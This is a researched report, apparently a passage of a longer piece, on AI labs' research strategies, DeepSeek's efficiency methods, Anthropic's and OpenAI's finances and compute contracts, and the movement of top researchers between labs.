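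Sutskever argues that AI has returned to an "age of research". According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks more data and compute will still bring improvements, but are unlikely to bring another leap like those of the past decade. In his view, the main problem is that models generalise much worse than people, needing far more examples to learn something and coping less well when a task changes. If he is right, a small lab that works out how to make models generalise better could overtake a large one that hasn't.

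SSI has not published research that would let outsiders judge this. By August 2026 it had more than 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), though The Economist put the total at $8 billion. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said its first model would be out around the end of that month. The model was rumoured to keep learning after training by changing its own parameters as it read. This would be an advance, because current language models hold new documents in temporary memory and lose them when the conversation ends. But SSI had not released a model publicly by the end of November, and the rumours remain unconfirmed. Globes also reported that investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

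Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, has moved into products much sooner. Murati argues that people should be able to adapt models to their own data and needs. According to Klan Kosova's *Mira Murati mes 100 figurave me ndikim në Inteligjencën Artificiale* (in Albanian), she has said that people who want to delegate everything in their lives to AI will be able to, but that others should not feel they have no choice. The company's first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt existing models. Murati previewed "interaction models" in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*), and in July the company released Inkling, an open-weight language model.

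By September the company reported revenue of more than $100 million a year, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. In November it launched Inkling 2 Small. ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quotes the company as saying it used reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. The company admitted that the model was wordy and not fully tuned for conversation. Murati's lab still has a distinctive idea about who should control a model, but it now trains its models much as the big labs do.

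### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and had never been money. The United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in 2022. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia's H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The company therefore looked for ways to do less computing per token and send less data between chips.

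Its most important method was a mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had used years earlier. In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their answers, weighted by those scores:

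output = Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(token), for the chosen experts only

In each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, the router chose eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert handled every token. The model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as many. The design saves computation but not memory, because the chips must still hold every expert in case the router chooses it. The router can also start sending most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained, so DeepSeek adjusted the router's scores during training to spread the work.

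DeepSeek used V3 as the basis for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. It first tried reinforcement learning alone. The model, R1-Zero, wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program gave a reward, r, for right answers and for putting the reasoning in the required format. The training method compared each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r

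If four of 16 solutions were right and earned 1 point each, and the others earned none, the right ones would have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then made the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method didn't need a second large model to estimate how good each attempt was. R1-Zero's score on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, and selected good solutions from the resulting model. It then trained the model on about 800,000 examples, including ordinary writing and question answering, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

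Many news reports said that R1 had cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek had calculated that figure in its report on V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek warned in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the price of buying the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek put the cost of that training at $294,000 in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

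These figures are consistent. A rival that already had the chips, staff and recipe might repeat the final V3 run for a few million dollars, but would need far more to develop the recipe itself. Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs, and said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He was a competitor arguing for stricter export controls. Even on his figures, DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply with inferior chips.

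DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, aiming to reduce the computation and memory needed for long documents and long tasks. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. V4 compresses the record of earlier text and looks up only some of it. DeepSeek reported that, with a million tokens of text, the larger version needed 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory that its predecessor, V3.2, required. This could help a lab with few chips run agents on long tasks. But any lab, inside or outside China, can adopt a published method, and a lab with more chips can do more with it.

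### Are the approaches becoming more alike?

The designs of several labs' language models have already become similar:

| Model | Lab | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
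| Inkling 2 Small (2026) | Thinking Machines Lab | 594 billion | 17 billion | 3% |

Moonshot said K2's architecture was close to DeepSeek-V3's. The labs' products are converging too. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI and Anthropic released several cheaper models within weeks of each other, and that both sold them mainly on price and on safety measures such as passing risky requests to another model. Customers who pay for programming agents give every lab a reason to train for the same tasks.

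The models also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models were especially likely to share errors, even when they came from different companies. Using several labs' models therefore offers less protection against errors than it would if the models erred independently. The result doesn't prove that the models work alike inside, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

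Benchmarks add to the pressure because most of them test what language models do. In November OpenAI proposed that labs use perplexity, along with other tests, as a shared measure of capability when they set safety limits. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* explains it as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

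Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A JEPA model doesn't assign probabilities to tokens, so it has no perplexity. OpenAI accepts in *People must remain in control of the future* that safety standards must suit different technical approaches. If perplexity nevertheless became the main measure, a world model could become very capable without approaching the limit, and its makers would struggle to show investors their progress.

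Investors are still funding a variety of approaches. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants to train models with less data and computing, raised $1 billion before it had a product, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Research-first companies like this are known as neolabs. The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion between them, and fewer than 35% had a commercial offering. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital used a broader definition and counted 119 with $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

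However, these companies have fewer distinct strategies than their number suggests. Former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August. It raised $1.2 billion to automate the research cycle, starting with machine learning, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do. Inc. Russia lists LeCun among Discovery Loop's private investors, so he has put some money into an approach that competes with his own.

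Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they earn anything. Investors can revalue a biotechnology company after each clinical trial. Neolabs have no equivalent, so their value depends largely on who founded them, who has joined and how eager other investors are. A neolab can therefore raise a billion dollars for an unusual idea without evidence, but it is vulnerable if investors lose patience. Thinking Machines already has customers who pay to adapt language models to their own data. AMI Labs, which has asked for about five years, will have to keep its investors' support with research results alone.

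## Funding and computing power

Neolabs get almost all their money from investors. The largest labs spend so much that each also needs a business to cover at least part of its costs, and the type of business affects which kinds of AI are most worth building.

### Four ways to pay for research

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Alphabet's net profit in 2024 was about $100 billion. By mid-2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors in total, according to Mint. A lab with such a rich parent can spend years on research that earns nothing, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, but the lab eventually has to be useful to the parent. A better model can make money for Google by keeping people on its search engine, and for Meta by getting them to spend more time in its apps, even if nobody pays for the model itself. Even profits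 on this scale may not be enough. In late October 2026, Meta was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

OpenAI relies on consumer subscriptions and very large investments. The company reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers (Verdict, *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*), so only about one user in 18 paid. Subscribers pay a fixed price, so those who use ChatGPT least are the most profitable. This gives OpenAI a reason to build an assistant that appeals to many people and costs little to run. OpenAI has added an $8 plan and advertisements, and it reportedly expects advertising to be its largest source of revenue by 2030 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Investors cover the shortfall.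 They put in $122 billion in the round that closed in March, which valued the company at $852 billion. To justify that valuation, OpenAI has to keep showing progress towards something much bigger than a chatbot.

Anthropic charges most of its customers by how much they use its models, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express. A company that gives Claude a long programming task pays far more than one that asks it a question, so revenue rises as the models become able to do longer tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then (a net revenue retention of about 900%). But customers who pay by use can leave quickly, and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

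xAI depends on the rest of SpaceX, whose rockets and satellite internet service earn money of their own. SpaceX also raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to WGCU. Musk can therefore fund xAI through years of losses without having to convince a separate group of investors. SpaceX has also begun renting its data centres to other AI companies, so it can make money from AI even if few people choose Grok. This creates an awkward choice, because chips that train the next Grok could be earning rent from a competitor.

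### What the accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 and amended a week later, gives an unusually detailed account of a frontier lab's finances. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo notes. OpenAI has not published its accounts. The OpenAI figures below are unconfirmed and come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

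| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–September 2026 | OpenAI, apparently 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $8.95 billion | about $10 billion | unknown |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion | $20.92 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI had similar operating losses relative to their revenue in 2025, if the OpenAI figures are right. Anthropic's running costs exceeded its revenue by about $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, and OpenAI's by about $1.60. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's loss fell to about four cents per dollar of revenue.

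Anthropic's net loss for the same half-year was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. Of this, $72.4 billion came from an accounting rule about convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion with notes that convert into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the notes are worth $3 billion, and the company must record a loss of $2 billion even though it hasn't paid any money.

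The notes are costly to the other shareholders, because the lenders get shares for much less than they are now worth. This cost doesn't reduce the money available for research. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash during the half-year, according to OnlyCFO in *Anthropic's S-1*. Its capital spending was only $482 million, since it rents most of its compute. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. OpenAI's reported net loss of $60.4 billion also included about $40 billion of charges beyond its operating loss, which Cape Fear Advisors attributes to the same kind of revaluation.

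OpenAI has grown quickly since then, but the newer figures come from both company statements and leaks. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March, a run rate of $24 billion a year. In October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, a source told Reuters that the run rate had reached $50 billion and that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, so Anthropic may be the larger business. However, Anthropic records the fees it pays to cloud companies that sell Claude as a cost. If OpenAI subtracts such fees before it reports revenue, the comparison overstates Anthropic's relative size.

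OpenAI also expects to keep losing money for longer. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* reported in June that the company projected spending about $122 billion on compute for research alone by 2028. OpenAI expected to use up $85 billion in cash that year, even if its sales doubled from the year before. The plan works only if investors or lenders supply enormous sums for several more years.

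### Dividing compute between research and customers

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to estimate how a lab shares its compute between research and customers. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. Subtracting both leaves the amount for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude:

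8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = $5.93 billion, or about 66% of the total

In the first half of 2025, the same calculation gives at least $1.20 billion, or about 52%. So although Anthropic served far more customers in 2026, research and internal use took a larger share of its compute. The new revenue paid for more chips, and most of them went to research. These are shares of spending, and the shares of chips could differ because some compute costs more. "Internal use" also includes employees using Claude for work unrelated to research.

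Putting so much compute into research probably cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. The company said demand had consistently exceeded what it could serve. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80, so moving a tenth of its compute from research to customers might have brought in around $6 billion more in six months. That is a rough upper estimate, because extra customers might have paid less than existing ones. Anthropic gave up that income for better models later, a reasonable choice for a company that earns most of its money from its newest models.

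The short life of each model also makes the profit on serving customers look better than it is. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, but this leaves out the cost of developing the model. Unlike a conventional software company, which can sell a program for years after writing it, Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to maintain its sales. When OnlyCFO counted half of research and development, an arbitrary share, as a cost of sales, the 85 cents fell to about 55.

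### Contracts that assume growth

A lab that orders too little compute has to turn customers away or rent more at short notice. Anthropic rented more in the third quarter of 2026, spending $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term compute. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The extra cost and $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity led to an operating loss, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

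Long contracts are cheaper, but the lab usually has to pay whether or not it needs the compute. Three of Anthropic's largest show how much the terms can vary:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
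| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The SpaceX contract is the most flexible and, for now, the most expensive per year. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal, and the price will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. SpaceX can also end the contract, so Anthropic could lose this compute when it needs it most.

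Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion in November and run until 2045. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that about $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. The company has well over $100 billion in the bank, which could carry it through a bad year but not through many.

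Dario Amodei has described the danger himself. In a podcast in early 2026, quoted by Hindustan Times, he said that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold growth. The gap widens every year:

actual revenue / planned revenue = (actual growth / planned growth)^years

In Amodei's example, a lab plans for its revenue to grow tenfold a year. If revenue grows fivefold instead, after one year it is half of what the lab planned, and after two years it is a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by about 4.7, slightly less than the fivefold growth in the example.

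However, Anthropic's contracts require far less than tenfold growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass that level within two quarters. The serious risk is that growth stops before the bills arrive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its spending, and that demand for its products may be close to saturation. Mowshowitz instead attributes the slowdown to users disliking several of Anthropic's models while being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

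Even if Mowshowitz is right, the slowdown shows how vulnerable a lab with these contracts is to competition. Customers can leave after one or two disappointing models, while the lab's payments for compute stay the same. Competition also lowers prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. OpenAI has larger spending plans and less certain income. It has raised its projected spending on compute through 2030 to about $750 billion.

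### Rivals that own and supply each other

The companies that sell compute to Anthropic also compete with it. Google, which makes the rival model Gemini, has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed another $20 billion, subject to performance targets. It will also receive about $121 billion for cloud computing, and it earns a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud service. Amazon has a similar arrangement. It has invested about $18 billion and will invest up to $15 billion more. Customers who bought Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, up from 11% three years earlier, according to Hindustan Times.

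Several companies have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independent labs. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. In November 2026, it and six other companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Nvidia also took part in that sale, and both Nvidia and Amazon have invested in OpenAI. These companies make money from AI whichever lab succeeds, as long as the labs keep buying chips and computing time.

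Owning part of a rival gives a company a reason to want it to succeed, but not necessarily much control over it. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to the cover of its prospectus. Their power comes more from their contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, and could favour their own models when they sell to customers or allocate compute. But Google would lose a valuable customer if it treated Anthropic badly, and Anthropic can move some work to Amazon's or Nvidia's chips.

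Critics call some of these arrangements circular because a cloud company invests in a lab, which then pays the money back as rent for computing power. The cloud company receives that rent as revenue even if nobody else wants the product, which can make an AI boom look healthier than it is. The criticism probably applies less to Anthropic in 2026 than it would have earlier, because its revenue in the first half of that year was almost twice its spending on compute, so it could pay those bills from sales. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reportedly made up close to half of its $34 billion in costs and exceeded its entire revenue for the year.

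Suppliers have also started to take on some of the risk of lending. In one kind of deal, a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. Anthropic gets the chips without borrowing money itself. But if Anthropic could not pay the rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders while losing one of its biggest customers.

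### What a stock market listing changes

The most immediate effect of a listing is to give outsiders more information. Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter, and its filings before the sale revealed the compute figures and contract terms above. One company's disclosures can also reveal another's confidential information. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, revealed what Anthropic was paying for SpaceX's data centres (quoted in Willison, 2026).

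OpenAI has kept its figures private so far. It announced in June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with regulators. It must publish a version at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* quotes the company as saying it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". OpenAI didn't say which plans, but a private company can make large losses or change its strategy without explaining itself to stock market investors every three months.

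Listed companies also face pressure to grow. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion, or 19 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Paying that much makes sense only if investors expect revenue to rise a great deal. Investors' expectations can change quickly. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, but cut their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances. A fall in technology shares in November lowered them further.

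Shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to do what they want, because its founders and trust keep control. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can even overrule the trust. But a low share price would still make shares less useful for paying staff and force Anthropic to give up a larger stake each time it raised money. Amodei has also said he hopes Anthropic can borrow as an investment-grade company, one that lenders consider unlikely to default. Lenders would want to see steady earnings first.

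Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some legal protection if they accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Delaware law requires them to weigh profit, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, but it doesn't say how much each should count. Courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. Directors could therefore delay a profitable model because they thought it dangerous, but they could also decide that releasing it served the public better.

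The listing makes this duty easier to enforce in one respect. Shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares to sue over whether the directors balanced these interests properly. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost roughly $26 billion. Only shareholders can bring such a suit, so a person harmed by Claude who owns no shares cannot. Those who do sue may well do so because they think the directors cared too much about safety.

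## Hiring and the movement of researchers

Labs need skilled researchers as well as money and chips, and they compete hardest for perhaps a few hundred who have led the training of frontier models. Many of these people changed employers in 2025 and 2026, some more than once.

### Why a few hundred people matter

Much of what these researchers know is unpublished. Labs publish some of the methods that worked but seldom the ones that failed, so a researcher who has seen the failures can tell a new team which experiments to skip. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running very large experiments, and the ability to recruit other good scientists.

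Researchers' knowledge is valuable because compute is expensive. Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 1% less compute would have saved the company about $59 million in those six months.

A bad technical decision can waste a large amount of computation. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model that used 288 billion parameters for each token and had a training set of more than 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training on all of that data would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Meta never released the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed several choices, including a change to attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. To save computation, many of Behemoth's layers split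 the text into blocks and related tokens only within a block, which made it harder for the model to follow long chains of reasoning. Meta also changed how it assigned tokens to experts partway through training. This is an outside firm's diagnosis, but an experienced researcher might have warned against each of these choices.

### Meta's recruitment in 2025

The weak reception of the Llama 4 models led Zuckerberg to rebuild Meta's AI team. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 Zuckerberg asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Wang recommended a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang left to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) points out that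 this money was not Wang's pay.

Meta then hired researchers from its rivals. Palazzolo and Huang counted 14 such hires within a few weeks, 11 of whom Zuckerberg named in a memo (*What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*). According to Siegler's *Zuck's Eleven*, seven of the 11 came from OpenAI, two from Google, and one each from Anthropic and the start-up Sesame.

Meta confirmed these hires but not what it paid for them. The most famous figure came from a competitor, OpenAI's Altman, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior leaders could get packages of that size, and that the money was not a simple signing bonus. Palazzolo and Huang estimated that the 14 researchers would together cost hundreds of millions of dollars in bonuses, salaries and shares, an average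 of between $14 million and $71 million each.

Newspapers reported larger offers to individuals. According to the New York Times, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years and doubled the offer after he declined. He then joined the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later.

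Some recruits did not stay long. Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI within a month (Fortune, 2025). Tulloch was leaving by September 2026, after waiting for the launch of Muse (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). But Meta was still attracting people, including Luke Metz, who joined in August after moving from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI earlier in the year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Wang was still Meta's AI chief in late November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

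The first models from Meta's lab trailed those of its rivals, according to Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026), which relays a Financial Times profile of Wang. In October 2026, 16 months after Wang arrived, Meta released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that Meta called frontier-class. The core team that builds the models has fewer than 200 people. Hiring probably helped Meta catch up, but so did spending on hardware. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double its 2025 total.

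### Direct hires, start-ups and licensing deals

Most researchers who move resign and sign a contract with another lab, as Deitke did when he accepted Meta's offer. Others start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion and is now valued at $5.1 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors received about 22% of the company, leaving Silver, his colleagues and future staff with a stake that few salaries can match.

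Researchers who leave to found a company sometimes keep ties to their former employer. Google will invest in the company that Jeff Dean and his colleagues left to start, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The Indian Express reports that more than 200 former DeepMind employees have founded start-ups.

A large company can also hire a start-up's best people and license its technology without buying the business. In August 2024 Google made such a deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google hired both founders and part of their research team, and received a non-exclusive licence to the company's language models. Character.AI continued under new management, and its investors were paid out. Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*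 gives the reported price as $2.7 billion.

American competition authorities normally review a purchase of that size before it goes ahead, but a licence combined with job offers may escape review. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid review. The arrangement also carried the risk that the researcher would leave. Google made Shazeer a co-lead of Gemini, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return.

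### Non-compete rules

Shazeer could immediately join a direct competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a rival after they leave. The law dates from 1872 and has an exception for people who sell a business. Since 2024 it has explicitly covered contracts signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

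Researchers who change labs still may not take confidential files or reveal trade secrets, which can include the knowledge that a method failed. But a lab would find it very hard to prove that a former employee avoided an experiment because of something they learned there.

English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such clauses to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. AI methods change quickly, so what a researcher knows about them may be out of date after a year.

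Research on other industries suggests that banning non-compete clauses makes workers more mobile. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that after Michigan began to allow the clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, inventors there became less likely to change employers than inventors in states that kept their bans. The effect was stronger for specialists in narrow fields. People who train frontier models are very narrow specialists, so California's ban has probably made them considerably more mobile.

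### How often researchers move

Two companies have measured the movement of researchers. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used its own database of professionals' careers. According to Nolan, the British firm Zeki Data used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
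|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire's percentages are old. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so they predate Meta's recruitment drive. Zeki's ratios are newer but depend heavily on how fast a lab is growing:

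hires per departure = 1 + (growth rate / departure rate)

If two labs each lose 10% of their staff a year, the one that grows by 20% will make three hires per departure, and the one that grows by 150% will make 16. Zeki puts the average annual growth of research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those rates, the same arithmetic implies that Anthropic loses about 7% of these staff a year and OpenAI about 21%. SignalFire's figures imply similar annual losses of about 11% and 18%. The estimates are rough because they combine different periods, but Anthropic does seem to retain a larger share of its researchers, even after allowing for its growth.

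DeepMind's position has weakened most clearly. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to two now. Of the people who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki also found a "net loss" in large language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of joiners. These figures are shares, so with two joiners for each leaver, DeepMind would still gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, although the newcomers may not replace the experience of those who left.

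Pay explains some of these moves. Shares in an unlisted lab can multiply in value, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff described colleagues hurrying to join such labs. Anthropic could offer such shares until it listed in November, and OpenAI still can. DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research may also have made it less attractive to scientists. In Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*, Hassabis attributed the movement between labs to a "ferociously competitive" job market.

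### Does movement make research faster?

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu traced this in the semiconductor industry by checking whether companies built on the patents of their new engineers' former employers. Such transfers were more likely when the engineer's expertise was far from the company's own, and when the company was less tied to its existing methods. Meta fit that description quite well in 2025, since it was behind in reasoning models and willing to start again.

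Nobody has measured the same effect among AI labs, which keep many methods secret instead of patenting them. One of Meta's recruits, Trapit Bansal, helped create OpenAI's first reasoning models. Meta could have learned much of the method without hiring anyone from OpenAI, however, because DeepSeek had published a working recipe for such a model in January 2025. The recruits' experience of making these methods work on very large clusters may have been more useful to Meta than their knowledge of the methods themselves.

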